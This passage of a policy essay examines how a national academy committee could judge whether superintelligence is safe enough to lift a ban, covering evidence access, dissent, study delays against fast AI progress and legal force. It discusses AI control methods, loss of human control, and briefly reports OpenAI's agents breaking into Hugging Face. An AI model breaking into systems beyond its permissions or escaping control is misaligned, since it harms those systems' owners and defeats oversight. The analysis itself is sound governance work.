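To review classified evidence, the academies could appoint members with security clearances, hold closed meetings as Section 15 allows, and publish an unclassified summary, as they did for spent fuel. But US clearances generally go only to citizens, which would rule out Yoshua Bengio and many younger alignment researchers. If only some members had clearances, the others would have to sign conclusions drawn from evidence they had never seen. Clearances also don't give members access to a company's files.

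Relying on tests by the UK institute or METR would be quicker, and their staff have skills and equipment that a part-time committee lacks. But the committee could inherit the testers' mistakes, as the Toyota case shows. To guard against this, it should see the raw results, question the testers in private, choose some of the tests itself and ask what the company refused to let the testers do.

A legal power to demand records would deal with refusals more directly. Because the academy is a private corporation, Congress would probably give that power to a federal agency, which would pass the records on to the academy. But agencies did not share all their evidence in time with the spent fuel and anthrax committees, so the law would also have to require the agency to share what it obtained. The law would have little effect on developers based abroad.

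If a ban on superintelligence were in force, Congress could get much of the effect of compelling companies to supply evidence by treating a refusal as a reason to keep the ban. Companies that wanted the ban lifted would then have to cooperate, although they would still know more than the committee about what they had left out. The best arrangement is probably a legal duty to supply records, combined with outside testers who can run the models and a few committee members cleared to read the government's classified assessments.

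Even if a committee could examine company models and classified evidence, most readers could not check its verdict. A sceptical scientist can check an ordinary report by looking up the studies it cites and redoing the calculations. When the evidence is restricted, she has to trust that the committee read the documents correctly and that the company handed over everything relevant. If she already distrusts the academies, a verdict based on secret evidence is unlikely to persuade her.

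Trust in the company's disclosures matters more for a finding of safety than for a warning. One well-documented failure can show that a control method is unreliable, even if every other record stays secret. But a finding that the method is reliable depends on no record showing such a failure, including any record the company withheld.

The academies could ask readers to take less on trust by settling some terms before the study starts. The contract should set a deadline for any security or trade-secret review, perhaps 60 days, and name someone other than the sponsor or the company to settle disputes over redactions. Documents that are no longer sensitive should go into a public file, as the FBI's did. The committee should publish a list of everything it requested but did not receive. If that list included the results of failed safety tests, for example, the committee should not conclude that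 superintelligence would be safe, however reassuring the rest of the evidence looked.

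## Reaching agreement: closed meetings, dissent and peer review

Once a committee has gathered whatever evidence it can get, its members have to agree on what the evidence shows. They do this in private, and readers later see a single text with every member's name on it. How much weight that agreement deserves depends on how the members reached it, and the National Academies keep most of that process secret.

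### From drafts to a single text

Individual members often write the sections closest to their expertise, with help from staff, but the National Academies treat the whole committee as the author and don't attribute sections to individuals. A statistician on a superintelligence committee would therefore share responsibility for a chapter on control methods, even if she had to trust a colleague on parts of it.

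Until the report comes out, members must turn down requests for early briefings or interviews about its findings. Conclusions can change up to the last moment, and a committee that has already described them to its sponsor may feel bound to a position the evidence doesn't fully support. Privacy also makes it easier for people to change their minds. An alignment researcher who has warned for years that a method will fail could concede in a closed meeting that new results resolve her objections. But privacy also shields a member who gives in because everyone else wants to finish after many meetings.

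The National Academies' *Guidelines for the Review of Products* require every author to approve both the draft sent to reviewers and the revised draft.

### What report review checks

The committee must answer the reviewers' comments in writing, though it need not accept them. Outside arbiters, called monitors, check its answers and may ask for more changes. When they are satisfied, they recommend the report to the Office of Peer Review, which makes the final decision to sign off, according to the National Academies. After that, only minor editorial corrections are allowed. The institution can also check titles and summaries further, which is sensible because many legislators will read only those.

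Under an older version of the guidelines, the most common fault in drafts was a conclusion or recommendation without adequate support. Review is designed to catch this fault. It does much less to show how many experts share the committee's view, because reviewers don't have to agree with the findings. Suppose eight reviewers read a report concluding that superintelligence is safe, and three of them think the conclusion is wrong but fairly argued. Those three have no grounds to stop the report, and the published version will list all eight names. A reader could easily mistake them for eight more scientists who agree.

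Readers can't find out what the reviewers thought, because their comments stay confidential permanently. Reviewers must delete the draft, and even after publication they should not reveal what they wrote or how the text changed. Confidentiality protects a young researcher who criticises a committee chair she may one day ask for a job. It also hides any serious objection that the monitors wrongly allowed the committee to dismiss.

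For a study of superintelligence, the academies should publish the reviewers' comments anonymously, along with the committee's answers. Because the field is small, some readers would guess who wrote what, and some reviewers would be less frank as a result. Publication still seems worthwhile because one overlooked objection could matter so much.

### How rare dissent is

There seems to be no official count of dissents. The booklet for new members says that most committees eventually issue a unanimous report, and the older review guidelines say that members fail to agree "on rare occasion". The National Academies were then producing 200 to 300 reports a year, so a dissent in 1% of them would have meant two or three a year. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer at Berkeley, said in 1995 that he had worked on 15 academy reports and dissented from one.

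The National Academies' older guidelines treat dissent as a last resort and limit it to 5,000 words. A dissenter may not go beyond the statement of task or misrepresent the majority, and any doubts about the content go to the chair of the Report Review Committee. But the report must mention the dissent in its introduction and table of contents, so readers are unlikely to miss it.

Even a count of dissents would be a poor guide to how often members disagree, because a member who objects to a sentence can negotiate a softer one and then sign the report without readers learning of the objection.

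### Radford and Rossi on low doses of radiation

In 1976 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked the academy to update its estimates of the harm to people from low doses of radiation. The resulting report is known as BEIR III, after the Committee on the Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiations. The committee had enough data on high doses, some of it from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but little reliable data on the doses most people might receive. It had to extend a curve relating dose to harm from high doses to low ones, and its members disagreed about the curve's shape.

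Under a linear model, a tenth of the dose causes a tenth as many extra cancers. Under a quadratic model, the number of extra cancers is proportional to the square of the dose, so a tenth of the dose causes only a hundredth as many. A linear-quadratic model adds the two effects, so the extra risk from a dose D is aD + bD², where a and b are constants.

The National Research Council's *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980) shows how much this choice mattered. It gives estimates for a million men who each receive a single dose of 10 rads, roughly a century's worth of natural background radiation. One set of calculations, all from the same data on bomb survivors, predicts about 1,415 extra cancers under the linear model, 648 under the linear-quadratic and 81 under the quadratic. (About 275,000 of the men would get cancer anyway. The figures leave out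 leukaemia and bone cancer.)

The committee's chairman, Edward Radford of the University of Pittsburgh, preferred the linear model. By his account, the subcommittee on cancer voted in October 1977 to use it for every cancer except leukaemia. Academy staff wanted the report finished in 1978, so the members never discussed in detail the scientific case for the different models. The academy approved the report in April 1979 and released it on May 2. It stopped distributing the report after learning that a significant number of members thought the section on cancer did not reflect the range of opinion on the committee.

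Philip Handler, the academy's president, appointed seven members to restate the disputed part. Their version, published in July 1980, preferred the linear-quadratic model and used the other two as upper and lower limits. According to the preface, the whole committee had reviewed it. But Radford wrote that his subcommittee never met to discuss the changes, that staff asked for comments by post and few members replied, and that nobody had rescinded the 1977 vote.

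In his dissent, Radford argued that the new estimates were too low. Recent studies of people exposed to 10 to 50 rads had generally found about the same risk per unit of dose as studies of higher doses, which is what a linear model predicts. He also thought some people might be unusually susceptible to radiation, which would make low doses more harmful than the average suggested. Many animal experiments pointed to a curve instead of a straight line, but he distrusted them because laboratory animals are inbred, short-lived and sheltered from much of what promotes cancer in people.

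Harald Rossi of Columbia University dissented in the opposite direction, favouring the pure quadratic model and its much lower estimates. He had helped develop a theory that radiation does lasting damage when pairs of small lesions in a cell combine, which would make low doses less harmful than a straight-line model implies. Radford objected that the evidence for this came from spiderwort plants, bacterial spores and the shortened lives of irradiated animals, and he did not think it showed how human cancer begins.

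Handler wrote in his covering letter to the EPA that the academy had needed the extra time to avoid giving "the false impression of a clear consensus where none exists". He told the agency that it could use the linear estimates if it wanted to be cautious, or the linear-quadratic ones if it wanted the scientists' best judgement. Other considerations, he added, might lead it to the quadratic ones. His advice was honest, but it let the EPA choose among estimates that differed by a factor of about 17 and cite the academy for any of them.

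The 1979 version is more worrying, because the academy approved and released it although many of its authors apparently did not accept its treatment of the central question. Reviewers are unlikely to catch this, since they see the text and not what its authors privately think of it. A superintelligence committee should therefore have every member sign the main findings individually, and should not count an unanswered email as agreement. The change of model between the two versions also suggests that much can depend on which members do the drafting.

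### Pigford on Yucca Mountain

In 1992 Congress asked the academy to advise the EPA on safety standards for the waste repository planned at Yucca Mountain. The advice carried unusual weight because the standards had to be "based upon and consistent with" the academy's findings, as the EPA later noted. Robert Fri of Resources for the Future, a research institute, chaired the committee of fifteen. Its members agreed on the answers to Congress's questions and on most of the method for checking whether the repository was safe, according to Fri's preface to the National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995). Pigford objected to one part of that method.

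The people most at risk from the waste will live far in the future, and scientists can't predict where they will settle or what they will drink. One approach is to imagine a subsistence farmer who gets all his water from a contaminated well and grows all his food with it. If his risk is acceptable, so is everybody else's. The other approach is to start from a real population, such as the people who lived 20 miles or more from the mountain in 1995. Analysts use data on these people to estimate how likely future residents are to live above the contaminated water, drill into it and eat crops irrigated with it. Since many of them probably would not, the calculated risk is lower.

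In a personal statement in the *EPA Yucca Mountain Standards Appendix* (Pigford, 1995), Pigford argued that the farmer was the only acceptable choice. Britain, Switzerland and several other countries already made similar assumptions, and the committee had identified no disposal project that used the alternative. He also thought the alternative was too easy to manipulate. Suppose ten people near the mountain each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of cancer. If analysts redraw the district to include 90 others who face almost none, the average falls to about 1 in 10,000, though the ten are in as much danger as before. "The repository would appear to be safer!" he wrote. If a less strict standard was justified, he preferred that the government openly raise the limit on risk rather than reach the same result through the calculation.

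He was blunter in an interview for *National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations on Yucca Mountain* (1995), saying the committee's approach would allow about 3,000 times as much radioactivity to escape as his own. He also said the committee had decided against using the farmer after early calculations showed doses far above the usual limits.

In his preface, Fri replied that the choice between the two methods was a matter of policy, not science. The committee had therefore described both as options for the regulators and taken no position, although some members might have preferred the other method as strongly as Pigford preferred his. Fri also wrote a separate appendix about the dissent. But in the interview he said the issue was whether to assume that the farmer would drill where the contamination was worst, and "the majority view of the committee said no". He added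 that over such long periods one could invent scenarios to make any project pass or fail.

Fri has a point about worst cases, since a standard that nothing could meet would be useless. But if a majority had a view, the preface made the committee sound more neutral than it was. The report also said that the decision should not be based on risks to a few people with "unusual habits or sensitivities", and Pigford took this as an argument against the farmer. Even if he was wrong about the method, his dissent showed readers that a technical procedure contained a judgement about whom to protect. A superintelligence committee would face a similar choice, because its estimate would depend on whether it assumed a typical developer or the most careless one.

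### What unanimity shows

If an academy picked a committee of 15 at random from a field in which 70% of people held some view, the chance that all 15 members held it would be 0.7 to the 15th power, or about 0.5%. The table gives the chance for other levels of agreement and committee sizes.

| Share of the field holding the view | All of 10 members | All of 15 members | All of 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|
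| 70% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 21% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 46% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 86% | 82% |

A random committee of 15 would have an even chance of starting out unanimous only if over 95% of the field agreed. If the academy deliberately includes opposing views, its committee should start out more divided than a random one. So if a committee on a disputed subject ends up unanimous, either the academy picked people who already agreed, some members persuaded the others, or they found wording vague enough for everyone to sign.

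Selection is the easiest of these to check, because a reader can compare the members' disclosed public positions with a survey of the field. If a third of alignment researchers thought current control methods would fail and no committee member had ever said so, the committee's agreement would mean little.

If the academy publishes its members' estimates of the risk from before and after the study, readers should be able to see signs of persuasion. Estimates that start far apart and finish close together suggest that something changed members' minds. It could have been a good argument or a forceful chair, so the report should also name the evidence that moved them. Other researchers could then judge whether that evidence justified the change. The most important reasons to publish are those of members who started out most sceptical and changed sides, because readers would learn more from them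 than from the number of signatures.

If members' final estimates are still far apart when they agree on a unanimous text, vague wording probably made the agreement possible. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 30% could both sign "current control methods are promising, but important uncertainties remain". They could not both sign "the chance of catastrophe over ten years is below 1%". A reader without access to the estimates can roughly test a finding by asking a few people what number they think it implies. If their answers range from 0.1% to 30%, the committee has agreed on little beyond the wording. Earlier drafts would show whether a definite claim had become vague, but those stay confidential too.

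### Whether a committee should aim for agreement

Some scholars think that experts try too hard to agree when they write assessments. Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues studied assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet for their book *Discerning Experts* (2019). They were concerned that experts who feel they must present a united view may play down or leave out whatever they cannot agree on. That can mislead readers about danger in particular, because the worst outcomes are often the most disputed. For example, the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise left out any rapid future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, which scientists did not yet know how to estimate. A hurried reader could have thought the IPCC had found that such acceleration would add nothing to sea-level rise.

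The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore object to the standard of unanimity. In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) they argue that a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that a minority whom the others can't dismiss improves that deliberation. Members can accept a position as the group's while openly reporting that some of them still disagree. On this view, the 1980 version of BEIR III was more trustworthy than the 1979 one because it reported more fully how far the members disagreed.

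The main argument for seeking agreement is that officials have to act, and they can use an agreed text. The BEIR III committee considered the scientific basis for estimating cancer risk at low doses inadequate, but it gave estimates anyway because regulators needed a position. An agency that receives three answers will probably choose the one it likes. Seeking agreement can also improve the reasoning, since a majority that needs every signature has to answer its sceptics instead of outvoting them.

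However, a member whose signature the others need can weaken a warning as easily as a reassurance. If superintelligence were banned, a weakened finding of safety would probably only prolong the ban, while a weakened warning might help to get it lifted. It would therefore be a worse error for a committee to tone down the fears of its most worried members to get a unanimous report.

The National Academies sensibly tell members to seek consensus, but not if that would substantially weaken their analysis. They accept that explaining a disagreement may be more useful than unanimous conclusions with little content. A superintelligence committee could agree on what researchers have tested and what they found, and then publish every member's estimate of the remaining risk. Congress would get a common account of the evidence and see how far apart the members' estimates were. It could still act on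 differing estimates if it had decided in advance which one to use, such as the highest.

### Agreement in the committee and agreement in the field

The consensus condition requires agreement across the field, which a unanimous committee does not establish. A committee can also be more divided than its field. If 95% of researchers agreed that superintelligence would be safe, a random committee of 15 would have a 54% chance of including at least one who didn't. A rule that any dissent defeats the consensus condition would block the verdict about half the time in that case. A survey measures agreement much better. A random sample of 1,000 researchers would estimate the level of agreement to within about three percentage points, provided that most of them answered.

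The two kinds of agreement may diverge during the study. After reading confidential company records for a year and a half, the members might have good reasons for a conclusion that most of their colleagues reject. Their judgement could well be better than the field's, but it would not meet the condition. The academy could survey researchers before the study begins and again some months after the report comes out. If the second survey showed that the report had persuaded them, Congress could treat the condition as met. If it showed that the field still disagreed, the ban should stay despite the favourable report from the 15 members.

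## How long a study takes and how long its findings last

A second survey some months after the report would lengthen an already slow process. In 2012 the National Academies told sponsors that studies typically took 6 to 18 months, but people inside the institution have given longer figures. *Science and Technology Advice to Congress* (Blair, 2006), testimony by a senior official of the academies, gives an average of 18 months. Government contracting often took another six to nine months, he said, even after Congress had passed a law requiring the study. *Informing Decisionmakers in Real Time*, a 2023 essay in Issues in Science and Technology by academy committee members and staff, puts a traditional consensus study at slightly under three years. The figures may differ partly because they count from different starting points. Virginia waited 28 months for its uranium report after the commission's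 formal request.

The academies and each study's sponsor agree on its length and cost, and *Our Study Process*, the academies' current guide, gives no usual figure for either. Blair thought studies had a reputation for being expensive partly because each one needs its own contract. But the $1.4 million that Virginia's study cost would be cheap for a question as important as superintelligence, and the delay is a bigger problem than the cost.

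### What the faster forms give up

The academies can finish a consensus study much sooner if they treat it as urgent. Blair mentions one on climate science that took a month and two others that took about six months. In 2025 the academies announced a fast-track review of the dangers of greenhouse gases in *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence* (Lowry, 2025) and published the review 41 days later.

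A fast-track study still has an appointed committee and peer review, and the academy still publishes it under its own name, but outsiders get less time to object. The public could comment on the climate committee's provisional members until September 11, according to CEI (2025), a free-market group that opposed the study, and the report came out on September 17. That committee could draw on decades of published research. A committee on superintelligence would have to negotiate for company records, so in six weeks it could probably do little more than review public papers.

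A rapid expert consultation is a short paper by a few named experts on an urgent, narrow question. The academies introduced the format in March 2020, when federal agencies needed advice on COVID-19. One network of social scientists at the academies published 18 of these papers in three years and could produce one in four to eight weeks, according to Issues in Science and Technology. But the whole process could take longer. In the summer of 2020, universities asked the network about COVID testing on campus, and the paper came out in December.

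A consultation takes less time because it has no committee of 10 to 20 people who must agree. Outside experts still review the draft, on a faster schedule. But the National Academies tell sponsors that the resulting papers "do not include consensus findings, conclusions, or recommendations". The authors alone are responsible for the content. They could warn Congress that a control method had failed, but they could not say in the academy's name that scientists agree superintelligence will be safe.

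### Eighteen months of AI progress

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster lately. Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute got 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using a version of the measure that requires success 80% of the time. METR's January figure for the period since 2024 was 89 days.

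If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. Over an 18-month study, it would therefore become about 23 times as long at the four-month rate and about 6 times as long at the seven-month rate.

| Kind of study | Time taken | Growth in horizon, doubling every 4 months | Growth in horizon, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track study | 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
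| Rapid expert consultation | 8 weeks | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Urgent consensus study | 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Average consensus study | 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
| The same, with 9 months of contracting | 27 months | 108 times | 14 times |

If the best model could do 16-hour tasks when the committee first met, then at the faster rate, the best model on the day the report was released could do tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. The committee might have no good way to check this. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR said its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and one model had already reached 16 hours that spring.

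Some findings would still hold for models with a horizon 23 times as long, and such models wouldn't necessarily be 23 times as dangerous. A finding that companies skip safety checks under pressure could stay true for decades, and so could a mathematical proof that some kind of guarantee is impossible. The findings that go out of date fastest are the ones a favourable verdict would need most, such as "this control method worked on every model we tested". The National Academies let committees update a draft to keep up with fast-moving technology, but only until review ends, so the newest tests in a report will already be some months old when it is published.

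These growth rates also come from a period without a ban. If a treaty limited the computing power available for training, as Scher and colleagues propose, horizons would probably grow more slowly, and the main drawback of a slow study would be a delay in the benefits of AI. A ban on superintelligence alone would slow that growth less, because companies could keep improving less capable AI.

### What academies have published on AI

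By late September 2026 the National Academies had published a good deal on AI but apparently no study of superintelligence or of humans losing control of AI. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) lists their main work. In 2024 a group of experts considered how to use AI responsibly in research. Two consensus studies followed in 2025, one on the future of work and the other on the benefits and risks of AI in the life sciences. A rapid expert consultation on cybersecurity came in 2026. Judging by their titles, two older items on the academies' own *Artificial Intelligence* page come closer to the subject: a 2025 feature on making machine learning safer in high-stakes settings and a 2022 commentary on human control of systems that use AI.

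The project codes for the two consensus studies suggest when each began. The study of work, coded DEPS-CSTB-21-03, seems to date from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The life sciences study has a 24 in its code, which suggests it began in 2024, and it came out in March 2025. The academies can evidently finish a study of AI faster than their average when the question is narrower.

The Royal Society has published *Machine Learning* (2017), on the technology's uses and social effects, and *Science in the Age of AI* (2024), on how AI is changing research. Neither is a study of whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

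*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna 2026) is an example of what the quick format can produce. Its three authors are Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, Paul England, formerly of Microsoft Research, and Giovanni Vigna of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Only England is listed as a member of an academy. A family fund paid for the work, with no agency or AI company as a sponsor. The three took advice from five outsiders, one from Google, and from the National Academies' forum on cyber resilience. Five other experts reviewed the draft, and a co-chair of the Report Review Committee oversaw the review, according to the paper's acknowledgments.

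The paper predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term, because an attacker can use it to find a weakness in fewer steps, while defenders still have to coordinate repairs across many systems and teams. In the longer run, it predicts that defenders could gain the advantage, because AI could check and repair an organisation's systems continuously. It also predicts that limits on access to the best models will give defenders some time but won't last.

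According to the National Academies summary, there are no widely accepted methods for measuring how well AI systems attack or defend computers, and these abilities are growing faster than the means of measuring them. The National Academies also note that generative AI comes with no clear guarantees about its behaviour, which even expert users sometimes can't predict or explain. If that is still true when a committee on superintelligence meets, the committee will find it hard to conclude that superintelligence is safe.

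The academies released the paper on June 24, 2026, and the next month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The paper's warning about attackers held up well, but the paper came out too early to discuss the incident readers would most want explained.

It also shows how easily readers could mistake a consultation for a ruling. Its statement of task excluded formal recommendations and policy advice, but the academies opened their press release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, by saying that the baseline level of cybersecurity across society "must rise".

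Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which is a research institute and not an academy, has come closer to the question of control. In September 2026 it published *Frontier AI Risks: A Practical Way Forward*, which lists misalignment and loss of human control among five priority threats, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. The institute's researchers found "broad consensus regarding the realistic possibility of catastrophic AI risk", which is nearly the opposite of the consensus that would lift a ban. They also called an AI "kill switch" a metaphor that engineers had yet to turn into a proven safeguard.

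The institute also thought that AI better than humans at all cognitive tasks could emerge within five years. The National Academies could complete two studies in that time, one after the other, if each took 27 months.

### Reports that stay as they are

After a report passes review and is published, the National Academies will not revise it or remove it from their website, "even if the context or the science has evolved". They make rare exceptions for small factual errors found soon after publication. If new evidence seriously challenges a report, their policy is only that they "may" examine the subject again.

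Leaving published reports unchanged lets readers see what scientists thought at the time, and it keeps a hostile government or donor from pressing the academies to rewrite an inconvenient page. The academy stopped distributing its 1979 radiation report and replaced the disputed part. Under the present policy, which is stricter, it would apparently have to leave the first version up and begin another study.

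The policy would make a verdict that lifted a ban easier to cite than to correct. Suppose an academy reported in 2029 that superintelligence would be safe, and a year later researchers found that the main control method failed on newer models. The 2029 report would stay on the academy's website, and a company could go on quoting it accurately. To contradict it with another academy report, somebody would have to get a new study approved and paid for, then wait for it to be finished. The sponsor of the first study might be satisfied with the original answer and have little reason to fund another.

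### Standing committees, scheduled reviews and expiry dates

The academies already run standing committees, whose members follow one subject over a long period. The COVID committee first met on March 11, 2020, and soon had a list of questions from its government sponsors, according to the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats* (2020). A standing committee on AI control could settle its members' conflicts of interest, security clearances and access to company records before anyone needed an answer. If a control method then failed, the committee could publish a warning within weeks. But the COVID committee worked mainly through rapid expert consultations, so a committee like it could raise an alarm but not renew a finding of safety. Its members might also grow too close to the companies they dealt with every month, so the academies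 would need to replace some members each year.

Congress could instead order a new consensus study every two years. That would guarantee a sponsor, and nobody would have to prove the old report wrong before a new study could start. However, two years is six doublings at the four-month rate, a 64-fold increase. Annual studies would cut that to 8-fold, but each study takes 18 months, so the academies would need two committees working at once. The ban would also stay lifted if a report were late, and the academies' study of the electricity grid came out five years late.

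An expiry date deals with lateness better, because the ban would return unless a new study renewed the verdict, which keeps the burden of proof where the consensus condition puts it. A committee could estimate the date from its evidence. If the evidence justified trusting a control method on models with horizons up to eight times as long as those tested, it would cover three doublings, or 12 months after the tests if horizons doubled every four months. The verdict would then have six months left if the report came out six months after the tests, and would expire on the day of release if the report took a year.

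Companies that spend billions of dollars on data centres would dislike such short permissions and lobby hard for renewal. The money already spent would then put pressure on the academy to approve each extension, much as the neighbours of the Ohio incinerator feared. A limit on training compute might work better than a date. The verdict could cover only systems trained with, say, up to four times the computing power of those the committee had tested. It would then not lapse early if progress slowed, though better algorithms could still make systems more capable without exceeding the limit.

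Neither kind of limit helps if a company builds an uncontrollable superintelligence while the permission is valid, because restoring the ban afterwards would not undo it. So Congress shouldn't lift the ban all at once. It could permit one larger training run at a time, have the standing committee watch the results, and require a new consensus study before the next run. With the groundwork already done, such a study might take six months, as some urgent ones have. Developers would have to wait for each study, and the wait would make them safer only if no competitor abroad was free to carry on.

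## Giving an academy's finding legal force

Developers would wait for an academy's report only if a law made them. Congress has often ordered academy studies, but the laws differ in what they require the government to do with the findings.

### Four levels of force

At the weakest level, Congress only receives a report. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 had the National Science Foundation pay for an academies study of AI and jobs, but no decision depended on the committee's findings. A president's order is less durable than a statute. In October 2023 President Biden told the Defense Department to commission an academies study of AI and biological threats. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, two months before the committee published its report.

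Neither study could stop a company from doing anything. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The Department of Energy would run the programme, rather than a national academy.

One level up, an agency has to consider scientific advice but doesn't have to follow it. A seven-member committee, which must include at least one member of the National Academy of Sciences, advises the EPA on national air pollution limits (D.C. Circuit 2002). If the EPA proposes a limit that differs in an important respect from the recommendations of the committee or the academy, the Clean Air Act requires it to explain why.

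At the third level, an agency's rule must be consistent with the academy's findings, and at the fourth, the agency cannot act without a finding from the academy.

| What the law requires | Example | If the agency disagrees with the academy |
|---|---|---|
| Congress receives the report | The 2020 law on AI and jobs | Nothing follows |
| The agency must consider the report | Agent Orange Act of 1991 | It must give reasons |
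| The agency's rule must be consistent with the report | Energy Policy Act of 1992, on Yucca Mountain | A court can strike down the rule |
| The agency may not act without the finding | Clean Air Act of 1970, on delaying car emission limits | It must leave things as they are |

British, German and EU law seems to stop at the second level, and often relies on bodies other than academies. The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to take a statutory committee's advice into account before they set a carbon budget, and to publish their reasons if they choose a different figure. The EU's AI Act allows a panel of independent experts to alert the AI Office to a dangerous general-purpose model, but the European Commission selects the panel and decides how to respond. Germany named the Leopoldina its national academy in 2008 without obliging ministers to follow its advice.

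### The Agent Orange Act

Vietnam veterans exposed to Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with dioxin, could rarely prove that it had caused a particular illness. The Agent Orange Act of 1991 eased that burden and directed the Department of Veterans Affairs to ask the academy to review the research every two years. For each disease, the reviewers considered whether it was statistically associated with exposure, how much the exposure raised veterans' risk, and whether there was a plausible biological mechanism.

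The academy's committees sorted diseases into four categories: sufficient evidence of an association, limited or suggestive evidence, inadequate evidence to decide, and limited or suggestive evidence of no association. The law left the decision on benefits to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, whatever category a disease was in. The Secretary had 60 days to judge whether the credible evidence for an association at least equalled the evidence against it. If it did, exposed veterans with the disease could receive benefits without proving what had caused it.

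Congress had therefore decided how much doubt to accept, and the scientists only had to describe the evidence. But the second category, "limited or suggestive" evidence, gave the Secretary wide discretion. The department accepted type 2 diabetes on that basis in 2001, but when the academy later put high blood pressure in the same category, the department left it off the list. A committee raised the condition to "sufficient" in 2018, but it stayed off the list until Congress added it in 2022.

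A committee on superintelligence could grade control methods in a similar way, so it would not have to give a single verdict that the evidence might not support. If the evidence for and against a method were equal, however, the ban should stay. Congress gave veterans the benefit of the doubt in such cases because a mistake in their favour would only cost money.

### Yucca Mountain's million years

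The academy had more power over Yucca Mountain, because the Energy Policy Act of 1992 required the EPA's radiation standards to be "based upon and consistent with" the academy's findings. EPA (2001) lists three specific questions that Congress put to the academy: whether a limit on individual doses would protect the public, whether people could guard the sealed site well enough to prevent a breach, and whether anyone could predict the chance of human intrusion over 10,000 years. None of them covered how long the radiation limit should last. The academy addressed that under a more general request for advice on reasonable standards, and its answer caused the main legal dispute.

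The academy's committee found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. It thought the site's geology was predictable for about a million years, and it recommended applying the limit at the time of greatest risk, which might be several hundred thousand years away. The EPA chose 10,000 years anyway, arguing that longer projections were too uncertain to regulate by and that the law did not absolutely bind it to the academy's report.

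The D.C. Circuit's *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004) struck down the 10,000-year limit. The judges accepted that the wording was ambiguous and that the EPA did not have to follow every detail of the academy's report. The congressional negotiators had written that the academy would provide guidance, while the EPA kept the authority to set standards. But the EPA had adopted a figure that the academy had expressly rejected. If it had instead started from the academy's recommendation and adjusted it for policy reasons, the judges wrote, "this might be a very different case". The EPA now had to write a rule consistent with the report or ask Congress for permission to depart from it.

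The same ruling shows how an agency can get around an academy. The EPA had set a separate limit for groundwater, and the nuclear industry's trade association objected that the academy had not recommended one. The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit because the academy's report contained no finding on the subject. An academies board had sharply criticised the groundwater limit in a 1999 letter, but the judges held that only the formal study counted.

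EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the limit of 15 millirems a year for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirems a year from then until one million years. The standards now covered the longer period the academy had recommended, but the limit for 99% of that period was almost seven times looser. The law had given the EPA one year from the academy's report to issue its standards, and this final version came 13 years after it.

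The judges in 2004 used the Chevron doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so judges now decide for themselves what a phrase like "consistent with" means. Congress would be wise to define such phrases in the statute.

### Car emissions and the academy's veto

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by 90% in their 1975 models. Nobody knew whether they could, so the law allowed the EPA to grant a one-year delay on four conditions. The delay had to be essential to the public interest, the companies had to have tried in good faith to meet the standards, and they had to show that the technology to do so was unavailable. The fourth condition was that a study by the National Academy of Sciences and other information had not indicated that the technology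 was available.

Five companies applied in 1972, and the EPA refused them all. The academy had reported that the necessary technology "is not available at this time". But it also thought larger manufacturers might succeed if, among other things, they could replace worn catalysts and drivers could buy low-lead fuel. The EPA cited this passage to support its refusal.

In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, Leventhal (1973) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the academy's conclusion was "necessary but not sufficient" for a delay, so a conclusion in the carmakers' favour did not entitle them to one. But the EPA could not reverse that conclusion by replacing the academy's assumptions with its own without explaining why its own were reliable.

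One such assumption was about how quickly emission controls wear out. To predict a Ford's hydrocarbon emissions at 50,000 miles, the EPA multiplied the car's emissions at 4,000 miles by 0.8, while the academy multiplied them by 2.5. If a car emitted 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA would expect 0.24 grams at 50,000, below the legal limit of 0.41, and the academy would expect 0.75, above it. The EPA never explained why old controls would work better than new ones. The court sent the case back to the EPA, which granted the delay that April, with interim limits.

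The fourth condition would have been met even if the academy had published nothing, because its study would not have "indicated" that the technology was available. The EPA could then have granted a delay on the other grounds. A superintelligence law with similar wording could let a company proceed because the academy had failed to finish its report.

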